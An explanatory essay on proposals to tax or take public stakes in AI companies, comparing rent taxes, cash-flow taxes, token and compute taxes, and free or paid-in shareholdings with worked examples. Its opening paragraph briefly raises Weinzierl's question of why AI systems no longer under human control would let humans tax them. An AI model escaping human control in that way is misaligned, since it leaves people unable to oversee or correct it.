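The Harvard economist Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, is less worried about taxing the normal return. Most countries already tax dividends, interest and corporate profits, and he thinks such taxes may help people accept the economic system as legitimate. That benefit could outweigh the loss of some investment, especially if AI had made everyone much richer. He also asks why AI systems that humans no longer controlled would let humans tax them. This question weakens the later stage of the framework, but the case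 for taxing rents in the first stage does not depend on the later one.

Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Korinek and Lockwood say that the company had no input into their analysis.

### Raising money without becoming an owner

Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier make the political case for a tax. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they share Senator Sanders's two goals of spreading AI's wealth and giving the public some control over the technology, but they think one instrument can't serve both well. If the state owned part of Nvidia, for example, its fund managers, like private investors, would want chip sales to grow. The government might then weaken regulation or protect the company from competitors.

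Sanders and Schneier would therefore tax the companies to raise money and use other measures for control. Besides regulation, they want governments to build public AI models that private companies would have to match or beat. Their example is Apertus, which researchers at Swiss universities trained on public supercomputers. It does not seriously compete with the best commercial models on performance, but Sanders and Schneier consider it far more transparent. A stronger public model could force private companies to lower their prices, which would leave less rent to tax.

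A tax also gives the government a financial interest in the industry. A treasury that collects half of all AI rents gains 50 cents for every dollar those rents grow, even if it owns no shares. Sanders and Schneier blame Norway's slow climate policy on its dependence on oil companies, but Norway both owns shares in those companies and taxes them heavily. Their stronger point is that a tax doesn't put public officials on company boards, where the law or their colleagues might expect them to put profit first.

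Pursuing the two goals in separate laws also carries a political risk. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that Congress can pass major tax legislation with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. Other bills often need a larger majority to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. Congress could therefore pass the tax but never pass the safety law meant to accompany it.

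### How far current proposals are from a rent tax

Sanders and Schneier's argument supports a rent tax, but they recommend a tax on tokens and Senator Warren's levy on data centres' energy. Neither falls specifically on rent, and most other proposals don't either. Of the 34 options in Ramzanali's survey, only the windfall-profits tax aims specifically at unusually high profits. The survey appeared in October 2026, as did Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence*.

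| Proposal | What it mainly falls on |
|---|---|
| Windfall-profits tax | Rent, if it gives full relief for losses |
| AI revenue tax or token tax on households | Consumption |
| AI revenue tax or token tax on businesses | The cost of production, including investment |
| Compute tax | Investment |
| Tax on data-centre construction or electricity | Investment and running costs |
| Slower deductions for equipment | Investment |

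Gordon and Patel observe that a windfall-profits tax would not discourage the use of AI. However, it might not raise much money for years. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. According to the Tax Foundation, Senator Mark Kelly's proposed AI Horizon Fund could draw on a tax on either AI profits or revenue, but Kelly has not specified which.

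Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax either the tokens a company sells or its revenue from AI, whichever gave the higher bill. In an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, Casar said this would stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. The worry is reasonable, since an expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* doubts that anyone can say exactly what a token is.

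Casar's tax would start low and rise if AI caused large job losses, so it would raise the most when displaced workers needed the most help. The revenue would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). However, the rate would depend on unemployment, not profit, so a company could face the highest rate while still losing money.

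Korinek and Lockwood accept a token tax that falls only on consumers. In an example on TaxProf Blog, someone who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter would pay this tax, but someone who uses it to design an advertising campaign would not. Taxing an advertising agency's tokens raises its costs, so it may use less AI than would be efficient. The state can instead leave the tokens untaxed, which lets the agency earn as much as possible, and then tax its profit.

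Token and revenue taxes resemble the royalties that governments charge on oil production. Boadway and Keen explain that governments like royalties because they bring in money from the first day of production and are often easier to administer than a profit tax. A 5 percent tax on Anthropic's revenue of nearly $47 billion a year would immediately start raising more than $2 billion a year. But royalties can lead companies to close oilfields too early. Similarly, an AI service that costs 97 cents to provide and sells for a dollar would become unprofitable under a 5 percent revenue tax.

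A compute tax, which applies to computing hardware or its use, would fall on investment more directly. Gordon and Patel say it would discourage the training that improves models and raise less revenue as training became more efficient. Some supporters want it to discourage investment. The Nobel laureate Simon Johnson calls it "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation", as quoted by the Cato Institute (2026), which rejects this reasoning. Korinek and Lockwood accept that such taxes could steer companies towards technology that helps workers, but only while human labour still has substantial value. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that automation will eventually create jobs by lowering prices and increasing demand, and recommends spending more on training and unemployment insurance instead.

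The case for taxing data centres rests on the harm their electricity use causes, not on rents. Faivre and Cen report that an Ohio utility told households to expect bills $27 higher in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. A tax on the centres' electricity would encourage companies to use less of it, and the revenue could compensate their neighbours. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax of this kind. The right rate depends on the harm, and a company that causes a lot of it may earn no rent.

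The existing corporate income tax may be closer to a rent tax than most of the new proposals. American companies can deduct much of their spending on equipment at once, as they could under a Brown tax. But they can also deduct interest, which a Brown tax would not allow, and the combination can turn the tax into a subsidy. Suppose a company borrows $100 at 8 percent to buy a computer that earns $108 a year later, so it breaks even. At a 21 percent rate, deducting the computer saves $21 immediately. A year later, the company deducts $8 of interest and pays $21 on the remaining $100. In effect, the government has lent it $21 without interest. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* (2026) warns that this treatment encourages companies to borrow heavily for data centres.

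Congress could move towards a rent tax by ending the interest deduction and keeping the immediate deduction for equipment. According to the Tax Foundation, Senator Sanders's report on automation instead proposes to end full deductions for equipment, which would increase the tax on investments that earn only a normal return.

### Paying companies that lose money

The Brown tax is neutral because the state shares in losses, but sharing losses is also its main political weakness. If OpenAI's projected losses matched its negative cash flow, a 50 percent tax would require the Treasury to pay the company about $7 billion for 2026 and $22 billion for 2023 to 2028. The British economist James Meade designed a general cash-flow tax on companies in 1978, but Austaxpolicy says nobody has tried it because of the possible payments to taxpayers.

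The cost of these payments would not be out of proportion to what the industry already receives. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. But a tax break is much less visible than a government cheque to an AI company. A few failed projects could also strain the budgets of poorer countries. Lund (2015), in *Optimal resource rent taxation when nations are credit constrained*, concludes that many countries would be unable or unwilling to guarantee such payments.

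The government could instead let companies deduct AI losses from their other profits, an approach that Lund discusses for mining. Google could use its deductions at once because its advertising business is profitable. OpenAI would have to wait until it made a profit, so the tax would give large technology groups an advantage over their independent rivals.

Under a resource rent tax, OpenAI would carry its losses forward with interest, but someone has to choose the interest rate. Garnaut and Clunies Ross (1979), in *The Neutrality of the Resource Rent Tax*, acknowledge that their tax is strictly neutral only if this rate relates correctly to the one investors use. Investors' rates differ from project to project, and companies have an incentive to exaggerate them. If the rate chosen for the tax is too low, the tax discourages investment, and if it is too high, the tax may raise nothing. Lund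 writes that Denmark's tax on oil rents once collected almost no revenue because its allowance was so generous.

The state could solve much of this problem by guaranteeing to refund any unused losses when a project ends. The company's claim would then be as safe as a government bond, so it would need to earn only the government bond rate, and officials would no longer have to guess how risky each AI project is. The state would still have to pay for failures, but later. Garnaut has since moved further in this direction. *Replacing Corporate Income Tax with a Cash Flow Tax* (Garnaut, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) proposes that Australia refund losses at the same rate and time as it taxes gains.

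### When high profits only repay risk

Critics of rent taxes also object that successful companies look more profitable than the industry as a whole. In the 1980s, the economists Ball and Bowers complained that people judged the resource rent tax by its effect on projects that had already succeeded, even though investors have to decide before they know the outcome. They compared a tax that takes part of any gains but bears none of the losses to a call option.

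A tax on gains with no relief for losses works like an option held by the state. Options are worth more when outcomes are more uncertain, so the tax falls most heavily on risky ventures. Suppose two companies each invest $100 million and expect to earn 10 percent on average, which is all that their investors require. The safer company ends up with either $120 million or $100 million, and the riskier one with either $210 million or $10 million, at even odds. A 50 percent tax on returns above 10 percent, with no relief for losses, costs the safer company $2.5 million on average and the riskier one $25 million, even though neither expects to earn any rent. Frontier AI is much more like the riskier company, so a windfall tax without loss relief could do a lot of damage.

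The Brown tax answers this objection without requiring officials to distinguish rent from quasi-rent, because on average it collects nothing from either company. If investors in AI do expect more than a normal return, the state collects half of the excess.

This works only for costs that appear in the company's accounts. A founder who turns down a high salary to work for years on a new idea bears a cost that the state does not share, but the state takes half of the reward. A tax close to 100 percent would leave the founder almost nothing. It would also give managers little reason to avoid waste, because the state would bear nearly all of its cost. Both problems are much smaller at moderate rates.

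Starting the tax late creates a larger problem. In the three-year example, a Brown tax that began in the second year would skip paying the $50 million refund but still collect half of the earnings. In first-year dollars, it would take $75 million from an investment with a rent of only $50 million. Congress could prevent this by letting AI companies enter their past losses, with interest, as an opening balance. OpenAI would then start with a large deduction, and the Treasury would wait even longer for its first payment.

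## The case against a special claim on AI companies

Public stakes in AI companies and rent taxes on them both treat the industry differently from the rest of the economy. Some critics oppose both measures because they think officials would misuse the shares and existing taxes already reach the profits. Others want the public to have more of the gains, but would rather tax capital, consumption or wealth in general, or have the state buy shares in all kinds of companies.

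### Fear of political control

David Sacks mainly worries that the Sanders plan would lead to censorship and surveillance. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, quotes his prediction that AI "will curate reality". Sacks thinks a government that owned the technology could rewrite history, watch its citizens and reserve benefits for people who behave as it likes. He told conservatives who fear a central bank digital currency that they should fear a central government AI even more. He blames AI executives for the plan's popularity because they spent years predicting mass job losses. According to NewsX, he does not believe those predictions.

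This is an argument against state control, so it applies most strongly to a bill that gives the state half the votes, much less to non-voting shares, and hardly at all to a tax. In *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, a Cato Institute article, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) describe how the government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to change its product for the Pentagon. They expect ownership to add to this kind of power. That seems likely, but their example also shows that a government can put pressure on AI companies without owning them.

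### A referee with money on the game

The federal government regulates AI companies, buys from them and can prosecute them. DeHaven (2026), in *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders’s Sovereign Wealth Fund*, compares a government that also owns their shares to a referee with a financial stake in the teams. Huddleston and DeHaven, like Nathan Sanders and Schneier, worry that ownership would weaken regulation. Huddleston and DeHaven add that a department choosing an AI supplier might prefer one the government partly owns. In a later article, *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, they predict that investors would look for companies that Washington favors and that start-ups would have to hire lobbyists. They note that after the Treasury took shares in General Motors and Chrysler in 2009, both companies faced political lobbying over which dealerships and factories to close.

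The American Action Forum expects customers to change their behaviour too. A business might choose an AI tool for its developer's ties to the White House instead of its quality. Private directors might also vote with the government's directors for fear of retaliation. The think tank doubts that the Sanders bill's ban on coordinating competitors would work, because the state's directors at every company would have the same official goals. For much the same reason, American law generally forbids anyone to be a director of two competing companies.

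Public shareholdings could lead to favouritism or weak competition, depending on which companies the state owns. A government that owned 5 percent of OpenAI and nothing else would have a reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic. The R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI* opposes even a stake of that size. A government that owned half of every large developer would gain little when one took customers from another, and would have more reason to protect them all from newcomers or let them compete less fiercely.

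The Cato writers also object to the Sanders bill on legal grounds. They cite their colleague Ilya Somin, who argues that taking half of a company's stock violates the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property without fair compensation. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that in 1929 the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells. That precedent supports collecting a tax in something other than money, but it does not settle whether a court would accept a 50 percent levy on the shares of one industry.

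### Betting on companies that may never make a profit

Huddleston and DeHaven compare AI in 2026 with the internet in 1996. Journalists later declared that Yahoo had won the search wars and wondered whether MySpace would ever lose its monopoly. A government that had invested based on those judgments would have chosen badly. By August 2026, some people were asking whether the leading AI developers would ever be sustainably profitable, according to Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*.

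If the state gets its shares free, it loses no money of its own when a company fails. But the American Action Forum expects politicians to come under pressure to put taxpayers' money into "both losers and winners". The title of the Schneier essay suggests this pressure has already begun.

A state that buys its shares takes a more direct risk. According to Schrager (2026), in *AI might be a great investment --- but not for the government*, Vice President JD Vance's proposal would have the government buy some shares in AI companies. She calls this a wager with borrowed money, because the United States runs a deficit. She also thinks the government has already bet on AI, since it taxes AI companies, their employees, their shareholders and everyone else who benefits from faster growth. If it wants to invest, she suggests call centres or organic farms, which might do well if AI does badly.

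Korinek and Lockwood reach the opposite conclusion because they fear that successful AI would shrink the revenue from wage taxes. Recent forecasts support Schrager's view. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, modelled several combinations of faster growth, job losses and rising inequality. Gordon and Patel report that AI reduced projected federal debt in every scenario, by 39 to 49 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) after three decades. The reduction was largest when workers lost their jobs and the gains went to the rich. Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, project up to $216 billion of extra federal revenue by 2030 if AI grows rapidly, though they warn that a shift of income from workers to capital could reduce the gain. Public shareholdings would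 be more useful as insurance if wages almost disappeared.

### Why some critics want no new tax either

Michel, Cato's director of tax policy, argues in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (2026) that the government already taxes AI rents heavily enough, because it taxes corporate profits twice. If a company earns $100, it pays $21 in corporate tax. When it distributes the other $79, a shareholder in the top bracket pays 23.8 percent of that, or about $18.80. The total is just under 40 percent, close to the top rate on wages.

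Michel agrees with Korinek and Lockwood on more than his title suggests. He writes that a tax system that did not penalise saving would exempt the normal return and tax anything above it at the same rate as wages, but Korinek and Lockwood would accept a much higher rate on rents.

Bunn and Muresiano (2026), in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, give the Tax Foundation's case for low tax rates that apply equally to every industry. They also oppose a special fund for workers who lose their jobs to AI. The United States already has such a programme for workers displaced by foreign trade, but few eligible people use it, mainly because it is hard to show that trade caused a particular layoff. Showing that AI caused one would be hard too, so they would improve ordinary unemployment insurance instead.

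### Taxing capital in general

Michel's 40 percent is a maximum that many shareholders never pay. Suppose a founder's shares rise from almost nothing to $10 billion. The founder owes no income tax on the gain until selling, when the tax could reach $2.38 billion. If the founder dies owning the shares, the heirs can sell them at once without owing income tax on the gain, because the law treats the value at death as their purchase price.

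Gordon and Patel would rather close such gaps than create a tax on AI. Congress could end the exemption at death, raise the rates on corporate profits and capital gains, or tax wealth directly. Wamhoff and colleagues set out general reforms alongside AI taxes and public stakes without choosing between them. They describe a bill from Senator Wyden that would tax very rich people each year on the rise in value of their traded shares. Once an AI company went public, this tax would reach its founder's fortune even if the company had never made a profit.

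Official projections without AI show federal debt rising from 101 percent of GDP to 175 percent by 2056. Even in Dynan and colleagues' best scenario, it reaches about 126 percent. But if Congress taxed the capital income in their job-loss scenario at ordinary rates, debt would fall below today's level. Gordon and Patel think no tax on AI alone could raise nearly enough to do that.

Michel prefers to tax consumption. In *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, he proposes to tax AI fortunes when their owners spend them and to end subsidies for the chips and power plants that data centres use. However, an owner who reinvested most of a fortune would pay little for decades.

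Supporters of a rent tax can reply that general taxes on capital are too low for a windfall. Governments can't raise these taxes very far because the taxes also fall on the normal returns of businesses such as bakeries and small factories. If an AI company earned $100 billion in economic rent, a 40 percent general tax would leave its owners $60 billion, while an 80 percent rent tax would leave them $20 billion.

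Supporters of public shares worry more that general taxes come too late. Wamhoff and colleagues recall that American industrialists made enormous fortunes before the country had a corporate or personal income tax to moderate them. Bunn and Muresiano accept that the value of AI shares does not yet reflect taxable profits. A levy paid in shares would give the state its claim immediately. Wyden's tax would shorten the wait, but owners of hard-to-value assets, such as shares in private companies, could still put off paying until they sold, though they would pay extra for the delay.

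### Who earns the income when software is cheap

A tax on AI developers could also miss the people who eventually earn the most from AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys ways to share AI's gains. In its model, the economy produces output from physical capital, which includes computer chips and robots, and cognitive work, which people or AI software can do.

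A robot without instructions produces nothing, and neither does a program without a computer. Whichever of the two is scarcer therefore earns more of the income. One simple version of their formula is

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ K + 0.5 ÷ S)

If K and S both equal 1, output is 1 and the owners of each receive half. If cheap software raises S to 9 and nobody builds more machines, output rises to 1.8 and the owners of the machines receive 90 percent.

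Growiec and colleagues expect something similar once AI can do all the essential work that people do. Machines become the bottleneck, so their owners' share of income approaches 100 percent, while the shares going to wages and AI software fall towards zero. If some essential tasks still require people, workers keep a substantial share, but software's share falls even then.

They therefore expect a tax on tokens to lose its effect over time, although at first it could reduce inequality more than a tax on capital. They favour two policies that reach the owners of machines. One is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital. People can't sell this right or add to it. The other is a universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everyone, financed by taxes on capital. Payments from universal basic capital grow automatically with the economy's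 capital. A basic income of $1,000 would soon become trivial in a fast-growing economy unless the law raised it in step with capital income, and capital owners would lobby against that. Owners might also move their capital abroad, so both policies would work better if countries acted together.

The survey contains no estimates of how quickly any of this would happen, and software's share of income could rise sharply before machines became the bottleneck. Growiec and colleagues also assume that income roughly follows what each input contributes, and they leave monopoly power unspecified. A developer that kept competitors out could earn much more than their model implies, and a special claim would be most valuable in that case. Their support for universal basic capital also leaves open how the state should acquire the capital. One version they discuss would force large companies to transfer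 some of their shares to a public fund.

### A fund that buys a little of everything

A state that does not know who will profit from AI can buy a small part of every company. Suppose AI developers are worth $2 trillion, chipmakers $8 trillion and all other companies $40 trillion. With $1 trillion, the state could buy half the shares in the AI developers or 2 percent of the shares in every company. Suppose AI then adds $10 trillion of value that investors had not expected.

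| What happens | Fund with half of the developers | Fund with 2% of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Developers gain $10 trillion | +$5 trillion | +$200 billion |
| Chipmakers gain $10 trillion | nothing | +$200 billion |
| Companies that use AI gain $10 trillion | nothing | +$200 billion |
| Developers' shares become worthless | –$1 trillion | –$40 billion |

The diversified fund gives up the chance of an enormous gain for a modest but much more certain one. It would also need to buy property if landlords were likely to profit, because much of the land is not owned by listed companies. If competition passed the gains to customers through lower prices, neither fund would earn anything from those gains, but the public would benefit as consumers.

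An ordinary share fund already invests heavily in AI. Seven technology companies investing in AI make up about a third of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). Even OpenAI's proposed fund would buy shares in companies that adopt AI as well as those that develop it, according to OraCore's *OpenAI’s public wealth fund pitch could reshape AI gains*.

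The fund's main weakness is that the state has to buy shares at the market price, which already includes any gains investors expect. A government without savings would have to borrow, raise taxes or cut other spending to buy them. If it set aside $100 billion a year and earned 5 percent after inflation, it would have about $1.26 trillion after ten years. It would need 31 years to reach the $7 trillion that the sponsors of Sanders's proposal expect at the start, and it could pay no dividends in the meantime.

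Alaska has built up its fund from oil revenue since 1976. Fortune (2026) reports that it now holds $91 billion and will pay each eligible resident $1,200 this year. DeHaven points out that Alaska and Norway, whose fund also came from oil, started with resources that they owned or controlled. The federal government has no comparable income to invest. A rent tax on AI companies could eventually supply the money, but that tax would itself be a special claim on them.

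## When a shareholding and a rent tax are the same claim

A 40 percent shareholding and a 40 percent rent tax can give a state the same money on the same days. The Oslo economist Lund (2014) makes this point about oilfields in *State participation and taxation in Norwegian petroleum*. A state that wants a neutral claim can either take a share in the field and pay that share of the costs, or tax the field's cash flow and pay the company in loss-making years. The cash consequences are the same, except perhaps when the company also owes tax in another country. *Cash Flow Analysis of Fiscal Regimes for Extractive Industries* (2024), an International Monetary Fund working paper, also treats a pure rent tax as equivalent to a stake for which the state pays in full.

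The reason is simple arithmetic. Call the public claim s. With a paid-in stake, the state pays a fraction s of every bill and receives the same fraction of every sale. With a cash-flow tax, it refunds the same fraction of the bills and takes the same fraction of the sales. Either way, the investors are left with 1 − s of each year's cash flow, so

investors' net present value = (1 − s) × original net present value

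An investment's net present value is the value today of its future receipts minus the value today of its costs. The factor 1 − s makes a rent tax neutral. A paid-in stake is neutral for the same reason, so it does not stop any worthwhile project.

The result depends on investors valuing a 60 percent share of a project at 60 percent of the whole project's value. This assumption is reasonable for a company whose shareholders spread their money widely. It fails for a company that insists on some minimum gain from every project, but such a company would object to a paid-in stake as much as to a tax.

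### One investment under different claims

Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a model that has an even chance of earning $300 million or nothing. The average gain is $50 million. The state claims 40 percent, there is no interest, and the investors care only about the average gain.

Under a cash-flow tax, the state refunds $40 million of the cost and takes $120 million of the proceeds if the model succeeds. The investors risk $60 million for an even chance of receiving $180 million, an average gain of $30 million. With a paid-in stake, the state contributes the $40 million at the start as a shareholder, and every other number is the same.

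Now suppose the state taxes profits but refunds nothing when a model fails. A successful model makes a profit of $200 million, on which the company pays $80 million in tax. The investors gain $120 million if the model succeeds and lose $100 million if it fails, so their average gain falls to $10 million.

A carried stake, a kind of shareholding used in the oil industry, works the same way. The private partner pays the state's share of the costs and recovers the money from the state's share of the proceeds. NRGI, a group that studies how countries govern their natural resources, describes the state as paying for its shares with the dividends it gives up (NRGI 2015). In the example, the state would receive $120 million after a success, repay $40 million and keep $80 million. After a failure, it would owe nothing. If it had guaranteed the debt, however, it would have to repay the $40 million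 either way, and the carried stake would amount to a paid-in stake bought on credit.

A free stake is harsher on investors, who pay the full $100 million but receive only 60 percent of the proceeds, either $180 million or nothing. They would lose $10 million on average, so they wouldn't invest. Boadway and Keen compare free shares to a tax on dividends. The state takes its percentage of everything that shareholders get back, including the money they put in.

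| Public claim of 40% | State's gain after success | State's gain after failure | Investors' average gain | The same, if success is worth only $240m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No claim | nothing | nothing | $50m | $20m |
| Cash-flow tax or paid-in stake | $80m | –$40m | $30m | $12m |
| Tax without loss refunds, or carried stake without a guarantee | $80m | nothing | $10m | –$8m |
| Free stake fixed in advance | $120m | nothing | –$10m | –$28m |

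The last column describes a less profitable model that is still worth building. The cash-flow tax leaves the investors $12 million of the model's $20 million average gain. The tax without refunds takes $56 million after a success and refunds nothing after a failure. The investors would lose $8 million on average, so the company never builds the model and the state gets no revenue from it.

With no public claim, success must be worth at least $200 million to justify the investment. A cash-flow tax leaves that threshold unchanged. The tax without refunds raises it to about $267 million, and the free stake to about $333 million.

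A lower rate would reduce the damage. To collect $20 million on average from the original model, the state needs a paid-in stake of 40 percent, a tax without refunds of 20 percent, or a free stake of about 13 percent. Investors keep $30 million on average in each case. But the tax and the free stake could still make less lucrative models unprofitable for investors. If success were worth $210 million, investors would gain an average of $3 million under the paid-in stake, but lose $6 million under the tax and $9 million under the free stake.

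The percentages in the political debate are therefore hard to compare. For the original model, a free stake of 5 percent would cost investors as much as a paid-in stake of 15 percent. The free 5 percent stake would raise the threshold for new investment only slightly, to about $211 million, while a free stake of 50 percent would raise it to $400 million.

### The treasury as a silent partner

Domar and Musgrave (1944), in *Proportional Income Taxation and Risk-Taking*, examined how an income tax divides risk between investors and the state. Beylin (2010), in *Tax Authority as Regulator and Equity Holder*, quotes their 1945 remark that with an income tax "Congress appoints the Treasury as [the investor's] partner". The Treasury always shares in the gains, but it shares in the losses only if the investor can deduct them from other income.

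With full relief for losses, the tax shrinks the possible loss as well as the possible gain, and investors may respond by taking more risk. Suppose the investors in the example could make the project two-thirds larger. They would spend about $167 million, of which the state would refund $67 million. A success would bring in $500 million, and they would keep $300 million. They would therefore be risking $100 million for an even chance of $300 million, as they would without the tax. In Domar and Musgrave's terms, the investors' private risk is unchanged, but the total risk has grown by two-thirds, and the state bears the difference.

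Investors can do this with shares they buy on a stock market, but not with a rare opportunity. An oil company can't make its field two-thirds larger, and an AI developer can't make the same discovery more than once. Economic rent usually comes from such opportunities, so a tax on it does reduce what the owners earn, even though the state shares the risk.

Brooks (2013), in *Taxation, Risk, and Portfolio Choice*, doubts that investors under an income tax would increase their risky holdings enough to offset the tax. The tax makes them poorer and therefore more cautious, and the larger holdings expose them to bigger losses than they would have accepted without it. This objection is weaker for a cash-flow tax, which exempts the normal return. In the example, investors who enlarge the project still can't lose more than $100 million.

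Sharing risk can make some projects possible. Boadway and Keen note that a proportional tax with full loss relief makes risky assets more attractive to cautious investors, because it narrows the range of outcomes. A backer who could afford to lose $60 million but not $100 million would turn down the model if it were untaxed, but might fund it with the state as a partner. A free stake would not help this backer, because the whole $100 million would still be at risk.

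Kaplow's *Taxation and Risk Taking* (1994) shows that a tax on investment returns is equivalent to a tax on the safe part of the return, or on initial wealth, combined with a change in the government's own investments. A treasury that taxes profits and fully relieves losses in effect already holds a stake in every company it taxes. Schrager's complaint that the American government has already bet on AI is therefore close to the theory, although the government's bet is smaller on companies that can't use their losses to reduce their tax.

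### Shares taken after the money is spent

A free stake can't deter an investment that investors have already made. Suppose the state takes 40 percent of the shares only after the company's model has succeeded. The company was worth $300 million, so the investors lose $120 million. They still want the company to be as valuable as possible, because they own 60 percent of it. The stake works like a one-time levy on wealth, such as the surprise tax that Korinek and Lockwood consider. It distorts nothing unless investors expect the state to take another stake.

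That expectation would not have to be very strong to matter. If success is worth $240 million, investors who thought a second levy of 40 percent was more than about 42 percent likely would refuse to build the next model.

AI companies keep spending, so it is often hard to say which investments they have already made. Where the money comes from matters more than when it is invested. If a company already has the $100 million for its next model in the bank when the state takes its shares, the free stake works like a paid-in stake for that model, and the project goes ahead.

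A company without cash must raise the $100 million from investors. If the state then receives free shares to keep its holding at 40 percent, the new investors are in the position shown in the last row of the table. The Sanders bill's rule on new shares could therefore deter far more investment than its original levy, which falls largely on money that companies have already spent.

The state can remedy this by paying the full price for its part of each new share issue. Boadway and Keen point out that its holding then works like a tax on dividends net of new capital, which is another version of the cash-flow tax and is neutral towards new investment. If the Treasury paid for its half of the new shares under the Sanders bill, a $10 billion data centre would need to be worth only $10 billion, instead of $20 billion, to justify building it, but the Treasury would have to put in $5 billion.

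### What a shareholder can do that a tax office can't

Even when a share and a tax bring in the same money, a shareholder has legal rights that a tax authority lacks. Beylin notes that a tax authority can't vote for directors, reward managers with part of its receipts, or threaten to sell its claim to someone who would be stricter with them. Directors also have no legal duty to look after its interests, as they do with shareholders.

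This affects how much money the state receives. Private shareholders gain when their company finds a way to pay less tax, but they can't reduce the dividend on the state's shares without reducing their own, provided that the shares are of the same kind. For this reason, according to Beylin, the legal scholar Herwig Schlunk proposed replacing the corporate income tax with virtual non-voting shares. Owners can still move profits to another company in which the state has no stake, as Google's shareholders might.

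A shareholding is closer to a tax when it comes with no votes and no board seat. Boadway and Keen suggest that an ownership stake may give the government information that a tax inspector can't easily get, and some influence over how aggressively the company avoids tax. But governments can give up much of this power. Lund notes that voting rules prevent the manager of Norway's direct oil stakes from deciding alone, even in fields where the state owns the majority.

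One advantage of a tax over a shareholding is that Congress can set different rates for different activities. A government could, for example, tax profits from medical research less than profits from advertising. A general shareholding would treat the two alike, because shares of the same class all receive the same dividend, wherever the profit came from.

Shares are also much easier to sell. After the company has spent its $100 million and before anyone knows whether the model works, the whole project is worth $150 million on average, so a paid-in stake of 40 percent is worth $60 million. The state paid $40 million for that stake and could sell it for a certain gain of $20 million. A treasury relying on the tax has to wait, and will collect either $120 million or nothing. Selling brings the money forward and passes the risk to the buyer, but does not make the state richer on average.

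### Dividends, debt and foreign taxes

Lund compares the tax with a direct share in a project, where the partners divide the cash as it comes in. Shares in a company are different because the directors decide when to pay dividends. If they reinvest the profit at a normal return, the shares should rise by enough to compensate the state for waiting. If they reinvest badly, the state loses along with the other shareholders, whereas under a cash-flow tax it would already have collected its part.

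Borrowing creates another gap, because a company pays its lenders before its shareholders. Suppose lenders supply $50 million of the $100 million. They get nothing if the investment fails, so they must receive $100 million if it succeeds to break even on average. The shareholders put in the other $50 million and receive either $200 million or nothing.

With a paid-in stake of 40 percent, the state now invests $20 million for an even chance of $80 million. Under the cash-flow tax, which excludes loans and interest, it still contributes $40 million for an even chance of $120 million. The state's average gain is $20 million in both cases, but the tax puts twice as much public money at risk.

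Debt matters more when the stake is free. With the loan, the state's 40 percent is worth $40 million on average, down from $60 million without it. Private investors put in $50 million and get back $60 million on average, so a project that the free stake alone would have stopped becomes worth doing. A government that takes free shares therefore gives companies a reason to borrow instead of selling shares. Borrowing lets some good projects go ahead, but it also makes the companies more likely to go bankrupt.

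Lund's original result makes an exception for foreign taxes. Many countries that tax their companies' worldwide profits give credit for income tax paid abroad, but not for profits that belong to a foreign partner. Suppose an American company earns $100 million in another country and faces a home tax rate of 21 percent, with full credit for foreign income tax. If the foreign government takes $40 million as a tax that qualifies for the credit, the company owes nothing more at home and keeps $60 million. If the government instead takes the $40 million as part-owner, the company owes $12.6 million at home on its own $60 million of profit and keeps $47.4 million.

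Lund gives this as one reason for Norway to combine a high petroleum tax with its direct stakes. The advantage may be shrinking, because more countries have stopped taxing profits their companies earn abroad. It would not affect an American government's claim on American AI companies, but it could matter to a country such as France if it wanted part of what those companies earn in France.

### New shares and new companies

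When a company issues new shares, the state's percentage holding can shrink, while a tax rate stays the same. If the state owns 40 million of a company's 100 million shares and the company sells another 25 million to investors, dilution reduces the state's holding to 32 percent. At a fair price, the state's shares are worth as much as before, because the company now has the investors' cash. But the state will receive only 32 percent of any later windfall that the buyers had not already paid for. If the company sells the new shares too cheaply to a friendly investor, the state loses money at once.

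To stay at 40 percent, the state would have to buy 10 million of the new shares. NRGI warns that such demands for cash may come at short notice and can strain the budgets of poorer countries. A cash-flow tax also requires the state to contribute, but less visibly. When the company spends the money it has raised, the state covers 40 percent of the spending through refunds or deductions and keeps its full claim on the profits.

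The difference is greater for companies that don't exist yet. A tax on AI rents would apply to a company founded next year as soon as it earned any, while a stake in today's developers would not cover that company. The American Action Forum observes that AI companies keep overtaking one another. This weakens the case for a stake, because a newcomer could take profits from the companies the state part-owns while the state held no shares in the newcomer. Congress could require each new company to hand over shares once it reached a certain size. But the founders and their backers would know this from the start, so for them it would be a free stake fixed in advance, the most damaging claim in the example.

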